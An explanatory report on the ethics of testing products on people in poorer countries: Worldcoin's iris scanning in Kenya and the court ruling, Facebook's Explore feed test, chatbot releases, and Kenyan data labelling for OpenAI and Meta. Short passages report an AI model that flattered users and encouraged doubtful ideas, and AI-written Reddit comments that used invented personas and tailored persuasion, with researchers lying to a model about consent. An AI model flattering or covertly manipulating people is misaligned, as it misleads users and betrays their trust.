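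A state cybercrime committee told Kenya's parliament that Worldcoin had entered the country disguised as research, according to The Standard's *Worldcoin came into Kenya disguised as a research project, Parliament told*. The project was a field test of an unfinished product, so research ethics rules did not cover it, as with other product tests, but Kenya had a data protection law that covered biometric data.

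### The offer in Kenya

Testing in Kenya began on 31 May 2021, according to CIPIT's *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*. Worldcoin first offered test users around the world $20 worth of its future currency, and later 25 tokens, which they could not yet spend. Months later, one of these users, a truck driver called Kudzanayi in an African country that BuzzFeed News did not name, mistook a reporter for a company representative and wrote, "They robbed me of my money."

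The tokens began trading in late July 2023. Kenyans who had signed up in 2021 then held $132 worth, while newcomers got about $59, according to Quartz. They could sell the tokens on a cryptocurrency exchange and withdraw the proceeds through M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile money service. The figure of 7,000 shillings comes from the court case, and other reports give different amounts because the price kept changing.

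CIPIT states that over 350,000 Kenyans registered within a week of the launch and made up a quarter of Worldcoin's users worldwide. The share looks too high, because Fortune (2023) put the worldwide total at more than 2.1 million by the end of July, which would make Kenya's share about a sixth. The one-week timing is also doubtful. Operators in the field tests had a target of around 500 sign-ups per week, and at that rate, registering 350,000 people in a week would have taken 700 Orbs. Some of the Kenyans had probably signed up before the launch.

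Operators in the field tests normally earned $3 per sign-up, and $6 for each one above their target. Those who signed up fewer than 500 people for two weeks in a row had to return their Orb. Paying recruiters per sign-up gives them a reason to explain as little as possible. The company instructed operators in writing not to call Worldcoin a great investment, but one operator said a company representative had advised, "Just tell people it's free money."

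The government suspended the project on 2 August 2023, after large crowds gathered at a Nairobi conference centre. The company called this a temporary pause "out of an abundance of caution" to control the crowds, in a statement quoted in JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023).

### The judgment of 5 May 2025

Five organisations, led by the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group, took the companies to court that August. In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), Justice Roselyne Aburili allowed the case even though the organisations had not been scanned themselves, because Kenya's constitution lets anyone sue in the public interest. She also held that the bill of rights binds private companies. Late in the case, the foreign companies objected that they had not been served with papers abroad. She dismissed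 the objection because they had a Kenyan agent and their Kenyan lawyers had already argued the case. The groups got a ruling on the merits in less than two years, whereas the families in Kano never got one.

Her first main finding concerned the data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people's rights and what the organisation will do about them. An organisation must make one before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. The Kenyan regulations list biometric data, large-scale processing and innovative technology as signs of high risk, and Worldcoin's project had all three. The law firm Michalsons reads the case to mean that the regulator expects an assessment before a company even tests a biometric system.

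A data protection impact assessment is the nearest equivalent in data law to review by an ethics committee, though the company writes it. Tools for Humanity, which developed the Orb, said it had submitted one in June 2022, more than a year after scanning began, and updated it in September 2023, after the suspension. The data protection commissioner's office had found the original unclear about the legal basis for collecting the data and about consent to send it abroad. The judge relied on the regulator's account and held, in a single sentence, that the companies had failed to conduct the assessment the law required.

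She also found that they had started without valid registration. The regulator did register Tools for Humanity's German company in September 2022 and its US company in April 2023 as "data controllers", which decide why and how to use data. But the Worldcoin Foundation's application was still pending, and Platinum De Plus, the Kenyan firm that signed people up, had not registered. The commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, told BuzzFeed News in 2022 that Worldcoin had until 14 July of that year to register, so the lack of registration in 2021 is less serious than it sounds.

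The judge was particularly critical of how the companies treated the regulator. In June 2022 the regulator told Tools for Humanity to restrict its use of Kenyan data for 60 days, or until it gave a clear legal basis. That September, the company's lawyers wrote that their clients would proceed, which the judge called "utter defiance". By then 83 days had passed since the regulator's instruction, so the company could argue that the restriction had run out. That argument doesn't apply to the regulator's letter of 30 May 2023, which told both Tools for Humanity companies to stop collecting the data immediately. The public launch in Kenya came about eight weeks later.

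She had other objections to how consent was obtained besides the payment. Worldcoin's disclosures were vague, and operators had sometimes installed the app and accepted the terms on users' behalf. The regulator pointed out that because one form covered several purposes, people could not agree to the identity check without also letting the company train AI on their irises. There was also no evidence that the companies had met the conditions for sending the data abroad.

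The companies said that people took part voluntarily and with informed consent, and denied exchanging ordinary currency for data. Blania told a parliamentary committee that they had always tried to operate "honestly and above all transparently". He also told MPs that the government's planned identity cards would keep more biometric data than the Orb did, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin boom hits a wall in Kenya, despite CEO’s pleas*. Even if accurate, this comparison doesn't address whether operators had clicked "accept" for their customers.

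The judge barred the companies from collecting or using Kenyan iris data without an adequate assessment, or with consent obtained by offering the cryptocurrency. She also gave them seven days to delete the data they already had, under the regulator's supervision. The groups had not asked for damages, and the people who had been scanned received none.

### Deletion

The regulator announced the deletion in a notice dated 20 January 2026, more than eight months after the judgment, according to Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026). Kagonye (2026), in *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans*, quotes the regulator as confirming that the company "has deleted all biometric data previously collected from Kenyan citizens". Kassait's office said it had overseen the deletion but, as TV47's *Worldcoin deletes biometric data collected from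 Kenyans in 2023* points out, did not disclose how many people or how much data it involved. The consent form had allowed transfers to the US, India, Japan, Britain and Germany, so a thorough check would have had to cover copies in several countries.

The court's order applied to the data and did not mention software. Deleting the Kenyan scans would prevent their future use, but if Worldcoin had already used them to improve its algorithms, it could keep the improvements.

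### Was the payment wrong?

The judge's reasoning about the tokens was roughly this:

1. The companies offered tokens to people who let the Orb scan them.
2. Vulnerable people who know little about their privacy rights may find such an offer irresistible.
3. They may then feel that they have to agree in order to get the reward, so they do not consent freely.
4. Without free consent, the companies had no right to the data.

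The third step is the weak one. Anyone who accepts a paid job or joins a paid drug trial has to agree in order to get the money, and nobody thinks that this alone makes the agreement invalid. A critic therefore has to say what was wrong with this payment in particular. The three main possibilities call for different remedies.

| Wrong | What it consists of | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Threatening to make people worse off if they refuse | Drop the threat |
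| Undue inducement | Making an offer so attractive that people misjudge a serious risk | Offer less, or make sure people understand the risk |
| Exploitation | Taking an unfair share of the gain from people in a weak position | Offer more |

Worldcoin did not coerce people by offering tokens, because a Kenyan who walked past the Orb was no worse off than before. The groups argued that people could not refuse without losing the tokens, but failing to gain something is different from losing something one already has. It would have been closer to a penalty if the company had taken tokens back from people who later withdrew their consent, as it would be if an employer required an iris scan for video meetings and dismissed anyone who refused.

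Undue inducement is a better objection. For many people in the queue, $50 was a lot of money for a scan that took less than a minute. The risk was also hard to judge, because nobody can replace their irises after a leak, and the harm might come years later. Immediate cash can easily outweigh a danger that people only half understand. The judge had good reason to worry about this, since she accepted that the disclosures were poor and that operators had agreed to the terms for some users.

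But poor people who want the money have not necessarily misjudged the risk. Someone may understand that a company will keep a picture of their eyes, think misuse is unlikely, and reasonably decide that $50 is worth the risk. The judge's findings quote nobody who had been scanned, so they don't show how many people would have refused if someone had explained the project properly. The facts she cited mostly point to a lack of information. Without the tokens, people would have been just as badly informed, though fewer would have signed up.

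Paying people to take part in research is normal. The US Common Rule requires researchers to minimise undue influence, but it does not forbid payment. Worldcoin's test images came mainly from paid participants, and collecting images this way is much easier to defend than the scanning in Nairobi, provided that the participants knew what they were taking part in.

Refusing to pay poor people can also wrong them. If Worldcoin had asked for the same scans without offering tokens, anyone who agreed would have taken the same privacy risk for nothing. A rule that payment is invalid whenever people need the money badly would allow companies to pay only those who don't need it. It would also treat poor adults as unable to make a decision that richer people can make. In KICTANet's *Deception and exploitation*, a contributor to a Kenyan technology policy mailing list argued similarly that if someone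 explains the scan and people agree to it, "we have to respect their choice". However, Worldcoin often failed to explain the scan.

The judge also wrote that the companies were "luring desperate and poor Kenyans", which sounds more like a charge of exploitation. Blania had told BuzzFeed News that Worldcoin planned to make money mainly from the rise in its currency's price, which would depend on getting tokens to as many people as possible. Worldcoin gave 350,000 Kenyans tokens worth about $16 million to $17.5 million at the court's prices. In May 2025, it sold tokens to investors for $135 million, though it's unclear how much of that value came from Kenyan sign-ups.

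The charge of exploitation is strongest for the early tests, when people gave their data for a currency that might never have existed. Many who complained to operators wanted the money the company had promised. Their problem was that they were paid too little, and a ban would not have helped them. Worldcoin could have paid in ordinary money on the day of the scan, so that users' payment did not depend on the project's success. By October 2026 the token had lost about 95% of its peak value.

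### Would the ruling bar paid research?

Taken literally, the judge's reasoning would threaten any Kenyan study that pays people for personal data. A university that offers phone credit for answering a health survey also gives poor people a reason to agree. An AI company that pays villagers to record their voices does the same, even if it explains exactly how it will use the recordings.

The orders are much narrower. They bind only the companies behind Worldcoin and their agents, and the ban on inducement mentions only the cryptocurrency. The judge wrote that incentives "without adequate transparency" could compromise consent, which suggests that a well-explained payment might be acceptable. She could also have reached her decision without the argument about payment, because the missing assessment, the unauthorised transfers and the operators who accepted terms for other people would have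 been enough.

The better reading is therefore that payment cannot make up for poor information. To comply under this reading, a company could have someone who earns no commission explain the project, ask separately for consent to AI training, and let people keep the money if they later withdraw. The company might still lose if a judge read the passage on irresistible offers literally. The regulator could reduce this uncertainty by publishing guidance on when companies may pay for data. The groups had asked the court to order guidelines on the commercial use of personal data, but the judge declined because the regulator was already working on legislation.

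### Did weak oversight decide where the scans took place?

Regulators elsewhere have also objected to the project. In October 2025 the Philippines' privacy commission ordered Tools for Humanity to stop. Like the Kenyan court, it found that the tokens made consent invalid, calling them "undue influence", as Torpey reports. Indonesia suspended the project in May 2025 over "suspicious activity", according to CoinGeek's *Kenya orders Worldcoin to cease biometric data collection*. Hong Kong, a rich city, had ordered it to stop scanning in May 2024 because collecting face and iris images was "unnecessary and excessive". Hong Kong's is the most useful of these objections because it applies regardless of how much a company pays or how willingly people agree.

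Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025) argues that most of the users were in Latin America, Africa and Asia because the company had started testing in places where people often have fewer legal protections. Some evidence from Kenya supports this. The country's regulator discovered the scanning in March 2022, about ten months after it began, and its communications authority told the court it had not known about the project. *Regulatory entrepreneurship's threat to digital sovereignty* (Mutung'u, Martin and Brewczyńska, 2026) concludes that Worldcoin took advantage of legal uncertainty in Kenya, with partial success, until political and legal resistance ended the project.

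But the company also tested the Orb in Germany, Norway and France, and said it wanted a sample that represented the whole world. Its tests in Germany, where it had an office, also weaken the claim that this was ethics dumping in the strict sense, although the operators' conduct in Kenya might well have been unacceptable in Germany. Kenya also acted sooner than some richer places. It suspended the scans in August 2023, while Spain and Portugal acted in March 2024 and Hong Kong in May 2024. Kenya's law was adequate as written, but the regulator still enforced it late.

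Poverty probably explains more than weak law does, because the same tokens attract more people where incomes are low. Reporters visited a shopping mall in Singapore, a rich country with a capable government, on six days in May and June 2024. Migrant workers made up most of the queue for the Orb, according to The Straits Times' *Queues spotted in S’pore as people get their eyes scanned for cryptocurrency*. One of them said that each worker received about 45 Singapore dollars in cash. An agent told them what to do and set up their accounts.

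## Facebook's news feed test in six countries

In October 2017, Facebook began a test that reorganised the news feeds of users in Sri Lanka, Guatemala, Bolivia, Cambodia, Serbia and Slovakia. These users could not choose whether to take part, unlike people in Nairobi, who could avoid Worldcoin's field test by staying out of the queue. Facebook's test lasted more than four months and caused some local news sites to lose a large share of their readers.

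### What the test changed

Facebook's news feed is the stream of posts, ranked by software, that people see when they open the site. Before the test, it mixed friends' posts with posts from "pages", the accounts used by news sites, businesses, charities and political parties. Facebook began separating the two on 19 October, according to Global Voices' *Facebook's ‘Explore Feed’ Experiment Is Hurting Small Businesses, NGOs, and Political Groups* (2017). Friends' posts and advertisements stayed in the main feed, while posts from pages moved to a second feed called Explore, which users had to open separately. A news story could still reach the main feed if a friend shared it or the publisher paid to promote it.

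In most countries, Explore was an optional extra that suggested unfamiliar pages. Terenzani (2017) explains in *Slovak publishers now know better than to panic about Facebook Explore* that users in the six test countries could not opt out of the split. Many may not have noticed it. When the Cambodian site Khmerload surveyed a small number of its readers, most seemed unaware that its posts had left their main feed.

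None of the editors whom The Atlantic reached for *When the Facebook Traffic Goes Away* (2017) had heard from Facebook before the test. Nieman Lab's *When a Facebook test moves news stories to a separate feed* (2017) reports that the Guatemalan site Soy502, a Facebook news partner, knew in advance but did not expect such a large drop. Filip Struhárik, a journalist at the Slovak newspaper Denník N, drew international attention to the change on 21 October. Two days later Adam Mosseri, then head of the news feed, wrote that Facebook wanted to find out whether people preferred separate places for personal and public posts. He said the company had no current plans to extend the test or to make pages pay for all their distribution. *Facebook’s arrogant and patronizing statement about changes to the News Feed* reproduces his post.

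The test came at a particularly bad time for Cambodia. Prime Minister Hun Sen's government was arresting journalists and closing newspapers, and Facebook had become an important independent source of news, according to a New York Times report carried by WRAL TechWire. In one survey the year before, Facebook had narrowly overtaken television as Cambodians' main news source. In November, during the test, Cambodia's Supreme Court dissolved the main opposition party.

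### How many readers the news sites lost

Publishers measured their losses by reach (the number of people who see a post on Facebook), interactions (likes, comments and shares) or traffic (visits to their own websites). Interactions can fall much more than traffic. Simon Smith, of Charles University in Prague, found that in Slovakia interactions with the top news sites' posts halved overnight but traffic to the sites fell surprisingly little.

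| Publisher | Country | What fell | Reported fall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soy502 | Guatemala | Traffic | 66% | Nieman Lab |
| Nómada | Guatemala | Traffic | 57% | Nieman Lab |
| Plaza Pública | Guatemala | Visits from Facebook | 48% | Nieman Lab |
| Khmerload | Cambodia | Reach of unpaid posts | About half | Nieman Lab |
| Mašina | Serbia | Reach | 58% | *When the Facebook Traffic Goes Away* |
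| Los Tiempos | Bolivia | Traffic | 30% to 60% | WRAL TechWire |

Some of these numbers probably overstate the effect. Nómada got just under half its traffic from Facebook, so even losing all its Facebook visits would not explain a 57% fall. Either the figure counts only visits from Facebook, or the September days the editor used for comparison were unusually busy. Guatemala was in political turmoil at the time, and Plaza Pública's director said his site had just had weeks of heavy sharing. He compared the test period with a typical week, which makes his figure of 48% more reliable.

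Comparing publishers in the test countries with similar ones nearby is a better check, because it removes changes that affected the whole region. The Media Development Investment Fund, which finances independent media, made this comparison in *Facebook News Feed Changes* (2018). It found that publishers' traffic in the test countries fell steeply relative to neighbouring markets, and warned that the number of times people saw or interacted with a page's posts could drop by 60% or more.

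Denník N, a larger Slovak outlet, had 3% fewer readers in November than a year earlier and nearly 6% fewer in December, according to Struhárik's account in *On the Receiving End of Being De-Prioritized in Facebook’s News Feed*. Facebook had long supplied about 40% of its readers, but supplied less than 30% that December. If Facebook's share was still 40% a year earlier, the number of readers arriving from Facebook fell by about 30% or more, while the number arriving from elsewhere rose by about a tenth. Smaller sites had fewer other sources of readers, and some lost tens of per cent of their traffic.

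The change may also have favoured false news. Slovak publishers thought so, according to StopFake. The Slovak Spectator's *Facebook ends with testing the criticised feature* (2018) reports that serious media lost more interactions than sites spreading hatred and disinformation. This is plausible because unpaid stories now depended on friends to share them, and people share sensational stories more readily than dull ones. But the publishers who complained were competing with those sites for attention, and Facebook did not accept that the test had increased misinformation.

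### How Facebook ended the test

Mosseri (2018) announced in *Ending the Explore Feed Test*, published on 1 March 2018, that people did not want two feeds. He said, without giving figures, that surveyed users were less satisfied with the posts they saw and that the split had not helped them connect more with friends and family. He acknowledged complaints that the test had made important information harder to find and that Facebook had explained it poorly, and said the company was changing how it decided where to test products.

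Publishers in the test countries did not get their old position back, because Facebook had announced in January that it would show users worldwide fewer posts from businesses and media. MDIF drew on these publishers' losses to advise other news sites on preparing for the global change, but nobody compensated those publishers.

### How an A/B test works

A company usually tries a new version of its website with an A/B test, in which it randomly divides users into two groups. Group A keeps the existing version and group B gets the new one. The company then compares an outcome, such as the share of users who comment. Because the assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be similar, so a large enough difference in the outcome is probably due to the change.

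Suppose 20% of the 10,000 people in group A comment on a given day, compared with 21% of the 10,000 in group B. The margin of error is about 1.1 percentage points, so the difference could easily be luck. With 100,000 people in each group, the margin shrinks to about 0.35 points and the result is fairly convincing. Facebook had about two billion users in 2017, so it could detect small effects by testing a tiny fraction of them.

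A standard A/B test assumes that the version one person sees does not affect anyone in the other group, which is often false on a social network. If Facebook had moved news out of the feed for half of Slovakia, people in that half would still have seen stories that friends in the other half found and shared. The test would have understated the effect of moving it for everyone. Changing a whole country's feed largely avoids this problem, because most people's friends live in the same country. The @Scale talk *Measurement and analysis of predictive feed ranking models on Instagram* covers country-level tests as one way to measure effects that spread between users.

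There can be a good technical reason to test on whole countries, although Facebook did not publicly give it for Explore. But testing this way concentrates the risk on a few publishers. If a news site gets 65% of its visits from Facebook, and the new feed cuts those visits by 60%, the site loses 39% of its traffic when the whole country gets the new feed. If Facebook tries the feed on a random 1% of users, the site loses about 0.4%. Facebook could have exposed a similar number of people by spreading the test thinly across the world, and hardly any publisher would have noticed.

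Khmerload's head, In Vichet, suggested testing on a subset of people in a country. Facebook could have learned much of what it said it wanted to know this way, since a random sample of users can report whether they like having two feeds. A random sample is worse for finding out whether friends talk to each other more when all of them have the new version. The talk on Instagram also covers a compromise, dividing the network into clusters of people who are mostly connected to one another and testing on some of the clusters. Facebook has used smaller groups for other changes. Nieman Lab reports that in a later test it reduced political content for a small percentage of people in Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and the US.

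### Why these six countries

Facebook never gave a specific reason for its choice. The Atlantic asked how it had selected the countries and got no response, while Nieman Lab got an answer that did not address conditions in any of them. Stevan Dojcinovic, who edits a Serbian investigative site, suspected that Facebook had picked small countries that Americans rarely think about. In Dojcinovic (2017), *Hey, Mark Zuckerberg*, he wrote that Serbians had no way to hold the company accountable except by criticising it publicly. (Victims of the war in Ethiopia have since tried another way, by suing Meta in Kenya over Facebook's ranking system.)

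Slovakia's inclusion in the test counts against the idea that Facebook was looking for weak regulation. The country has been in the EU since 2004 and had a data protection regulator and a law based on EU rules, so a company mainly trying to avoid regulators would have had little reason to include it. Legal considerations may still have influenced Facebook's choice of the other five countries.

Weak law is also a poor explanation because in 2017 neither the EU nor the US required a platform to get approval before changing how it ranked news. Facebook could probably have run the same test on all of Ohio without breaking any law, so the test was not ethics dumping in the strict sense. But in Ohio it would have faced far more pressure from Congress, the American press and advertisers. The six countries had little such influence over the company, and Slovakia, with 5.4 million people, had little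 more than the others.

Since the test, the EU has passed the Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires very large platforms to assess risks to civic debate, elections and media freedom before they introduce features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. If Facebook repeated the test today, the law would probably require an assessment for Slovakia but not for Cambodia. This gives a company that wants to avoid the work a reason to leave Slovakia out.

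### When academics run the experiment

Ethics committees rarely review tests like Explore, because the Common Rule does not cover most product tests that companies fund themselves. Users have usually accepted terms of service that let the company change what they see. Academics work under stricter rules, but these do not always apply when a company collects the data.

In January 2012, Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 people for a week. It left out a share of the posts containing positive words for some people, and negative words for others. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly less positively. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics with ties to Cornell University published the result in 2014 as evidence of "emotional contagion", the spread of moods from one person to another. The effect was tiny, about one fewer emotional word per thousand over the following week,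 according to Kramer in The New York Times' *Facebook Tinkers With Users’ Emotions in News Feed Experiment* (2014).

Many users were angry that nobody had asked for their consent. Cornell's ethics committee decided it did not need to review the project, because Facebook had run the experiment and the university's researchers had worked only with the results. The journal added an expression of concern about consent but did not withdraw the paper. Facebook defended its "strong internal review process" in a statement quoted in *Everything We Know About Facebook’s Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment*. Later that year, it announced a more thorough process. Mosseri did not mention any such review in his posts about Explore.

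Researchers at the University of Zurich had to take an experiment more deceptive than Facebook's to an ethics committee. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some comments were written in the voices of invented characters, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, one model guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts so that a second model could tailor the argument. The researchers falsely told the first model that the users had given informed consent.

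The faculty's ethics committee had warned that the project would be exceptionally difficult. It advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and obey the forum's rules, which prohibited undisclosed AI comments. But its advice was not binding, and the researchers went ahead without following it. When the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team agreed not to publish its results.

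The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion using old posts copied from the same forum, without experimenting on its members. This is a good objection on privacy and deception, but asking paid raters whether an argument is persuasive cannot show whether it changes the mind of someone who holds the opposite view.

The Zurich researchers deceived people more seriously than Facebook did with Explore. But Explore affected far more people and put several newsrooms at financial risk, and no outside body could discipline Mosseri's team.

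### The A/B illusion

Some researchers think that the anger at company experiments is largely misplaced. Michelle Meyer, an American bioethicist and lawyer, made the argument in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), using the emotional contagion study as an example. It goes roughly like this:

1. A company has two policies, A and B, and does not know which is better.
2. People would accept it if the company simply gave everyone A, or gave everyone B.
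3. In a randomised test, each person gets either A or B, so nobody gets anything that would be objectionable as a general policy.
4. The test also shows which policy is better, and this helps later users.
5. People who accept either policy untested should therefore not object to the test.

Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for the mistake of comparing an experiment with a normal state that people assume is safe but nobody has tested. Facebook's feed was already affecting people's moods in 2012, and Kramer said he wanted to investigate a common worry that friends' cheerful posts made people feel left out. If that worry had been right, the untested feed would have been doing harm every day.

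Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) looked for the illusion in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, which reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps that prevent infections. One group of participants read that the director had the steps printed on all doctors' badges, and another read that the director hung posters of them in all the treatment rooms. A third group read that the director randomly assigned patients to one method or the other and would adopt whichever saved more lives. On average, people rated the experiment as less appropriate than either method alone. People with more education or scientific knowledge reacted in much the same way.

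These averages can mislead, however. Suppose 20% of people dislike badges and a different 20% dislike posters. Each method has 80% support, but 40% of people dislike something in the experiment, even if none of them objects to experiments as such. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) made a similar argument in *Critical Condition* and found that people disliked a company's experiment no more than its worst part. Heck and colleagues then had the same people judge both policies and the experiment, and still found some who approved of both policies but objected to comparing them. The illusion therefore seems real, but it probably explains less of the opposition than the first averages suggested. The participants were mostly Americans judging hypothetical cases, so their answers are a poor guide to what Cambodians thought of Explore.

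The argument works fairly well for the emotional contagion study but badly for Explore. Facebook's users and publishers disliked the divided feed itself, so the second step fails. The third step also fails if Mosseri was telling the truth when he said Facebook had no plans to extend the test. Without the test, the six countries would have kept the old feed until Facebook changed it globally the next year. The test gave them a worse feed, and most of what Facebook learned was useful to it elsewhere.

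Consent also matters more in a test on a whole country because the test affects people who can't opt out. A reader who dislikes a new feed can use Facebook less, but a publisher can't leave the experiment while its readers remain in it. Nor can a Cambodian who never uses Facebook avoid the effects of independent newspapers losing readers. Individual consent forms would not solve this, since a news site could lose its audience even if every reader had signed one.

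Meyer's defenders could fairly reply that Facebook's global change in January 2018 imposed a similar risk on far more people, and that few critics called it an experiment. If a company is going to reduce news for everyone, it is better to try the change on a small scale first. But this argument supports small random tests much more than it supports Explore. A company that needs to test a whole country could at least warn local publishers, avoid places in political crisis and decide in advance how large a loss of readers would end the test.

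Researchers can get users' consent for some feed experiments. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta reduced posts from unreliable sources in the feeds of American users who had agreed to take part, according to the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media*. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) reports that the change had no measurable effect on these users' beliefs. A study of volunteers like this can measure how a feed affects its readers, but not how changing everyone's feed would affect a country's newspapers.

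### AI chatbots released one country at a time

AI companies also run A/B tests on their chatbots, and these can miss harm that users don't recognise. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT after users in small A/B tests seemed to like it. The new version flattered people and encouraged doubtful ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Some of its own testers had felt before the release that something was slightly wrong, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers.

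The best-documented chatbot experiments in poorer countries come from outside the AI companies. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, published by World Bank researchers in 2025, reports on a six-week programme held in Benin City, Nigeria, the year before. The researchers offered randomly chosen secondary school students teacher-supervised after-school English lessons with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot then running on OpenAI's GPT-4. On a final test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, students offered the lessons scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the comparison group, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The comparison group got no extra lessons, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the chatbot rather than the extra teaching.

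Company releases are much harder to assess. In August 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, a cheaper subscription, in India at 399 rupees a month (under $5), and said it would learn from feedback there before expanding to other countries. From November, it offered Indians a free year. OpenAI could train its models on users' conversations unless they changed a setting. The risk was much smaller than in the Facebook test, because people chose to sign up and got a service they might not otherwise have been able to afford. OpenAI does not try everything in poorer countries first. For example, it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the US in early 2026.

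But in its launch announcement for India, OpenAI gave the price and usage limits without explaining what it would measure or what would make it stop. AI companies generally disclose too little about such launches for outsiders to tell an experiment on a country from an ordinary staggered release. A short public notice before each launch, listing the outcomes the company will track and the harms that would end the trial, would take little work and give local regulators something to check afterwards.

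## Data labelling in Nairobi for OpenAI and Meta

In 2021 and 2022, labellers at the firm Sama in Nairobi read descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train software to recognise them. In 2026, Sama labellers told reporters that they had watched strangers undress and have sex in footage from Meta's smart glasses. No ethics committee had to approve the work, although it could harm the labellers as much as many experiments could.

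### What labellers do

Many AI systems learn from examples that people have marked with the right answer. To train software for a self-driving car, labellers draw boxes around the cars and pedestrians in thousands of street scenes, and the software adjusts until its boxes match theirs. Others circle abnormalities on medical scans, according to CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future*. Some of Meta's labellers read transcripts of conversations with its AI assistant and checked the answers.

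OpenAI needed labelled text to build a safety filter. GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, had learned from hundreds of billions of words from the internet, and it sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist text. People could not have cleaned so much training data by hand, so OpenAI wanted a second model that could recognise abusive text. A few dozen labellers would read tens of thousands of passages, including the worst of the material, and sort them by type. The second model would learn from their decisions to sort new passages itself. OpenAI could then use it to check ChatGPT's answers and to filter billions of words of training data for later models.

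### OpenAI's contracts with Sama

Perrigo (2023) gives the fullest account of this work in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, based on payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen workers formed three teams, which labelled material on sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

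Three of the workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70. Some passages were more than 1,000 words long, and reading 1,000 words takes about four minutes at an ordinary pace. At 250 passages a shift, a worker had just over two minutes for each, compared with nearly eight minutes at 70.

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. The workers' share depends on whose figures are right:

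| Worker | Take-home pay per hour | Share of the $12.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior labeller, lowest pay that Perrigo reports | $1.32 | 11% |
| Junior labeller who exceeded every target | $1.44 | 12% |
| Senior labeller who met every target | $2.00 | 16% |
| Lowest pay, according to Sama | $1.46 | 12% |
| Highest pay, according to Sama | $3.74 | 30% |

Sama did not say which jobs paid $3.74. It said the $12.50 fee also covered its offices, staff benefits and team leaders, and the wages in the table are after tax, so the rest of the fee was not all profit. Without a breakdown of those costs, outsiders can't tell how much Sama kept. The workers' small share of the fee is therefore a reason to ask whether they were exploited, but not enough to show that they were.

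In February 2022, Sama also began collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered a sample of 1,400 for $787.50. A billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's code for images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal to possess in the US. Sama said that after the work began, OpenAI sent instructions mentioning illegal categories. OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication, and that it had never wanted such images and had not opened the files.

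Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI within weeks, eight months early, and gave the images as the reason. But four employees said managers had told them the company was reacting to a TIME article about its work for Facebook. Most of the labellers moved to other projects and lost a monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, and others lost their jobs. One labeller recalled telling managers that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families".

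### The footage from Meta's glasses

Meta's smart glasses have a camera and an AI assistant. A wearer can say "Hey Meta" and ask what a plant is, and the glasses take a picture for the software to examine. According to UploadVR, the glasses sometimes wrongly detect the phrase and capture something the wearer didn't mean to share. In the US and Canada, a live mode can capture video clips. Meta sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses*.

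Two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, published the Sama workers' accounts on 27 February 2026. TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses say they see users’ most intimate* covered the story in Africa. The workers labelled and described what the glasses' cameras had recorded. They said they had seen people naked, using the toilet and having sex, and The Decoder reports that bank cards were also visible. In one case, a man's glasses kept recording in a bedroom where a woman, apparently his wife, then undressed.

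The British data protection regulator wrote to Meta shortly afterwards and called the report "concerning". Kenya's regulator opened an investigation, and consumers in the US sued Meta over its claim that the glasses were "designed for privacy, controlled by you". Meta paused its work with Sama in March and then ended the contract. On 16 April, Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice of redundancy. That was about a third of its Kenyan workforce, which Fairwork (2025), a University of Oxford project that scores employers, had put at just over 3,000.

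### Why Meta ended the contract

Meta told the BBC, whose report MyJoyOnline republished, that it had ended the work because Sama didn't "meet our standards". Meta did not say which standards. Sama replied that Meta had never notified it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, who is suing Meta over earlier work at Sama, believes that Meta meant "standards of secrecy" and wanted to stop workers from talking about what they saw. Meta has not answered that allegation.

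The redundancies came less than seven weeks after the Swedish report, which fits Wambalo's explanation. The timing would also fit if Meta had found a real problem while looking into the workers' claims, or if it wanted to look decisive while regulators were asking questions. Meta could settle much of this by naming the standard. If it was confidentiality, Meta's reason would be almost the same as the workers' accusation, because the breach would be telling journalists about the footage.

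Whatever Meta's motive, more than a thousand workers lost their jobs because of the disclosure, though only a few of them had spoken to the newspapers. Other labellers who see something wrong now have a strong reason to keep quiet. Meta could have avoided this by fixing its data collection and keeping the workers employed on other material while it investigated.

### Whose consent was missing

The people in the footage had the least say. Meta said it gets "clear user consent" for human review, and Fortune (2026) reports that the clips came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training, but The Decoder reports that users can't turn off some of the processing. A wearer who accepts the terms still can't consent for a spouse who walks into the bedroom. A small light on the frame shows other people that the camera is on, but not that a stranger in Nairobi may watch the recording.

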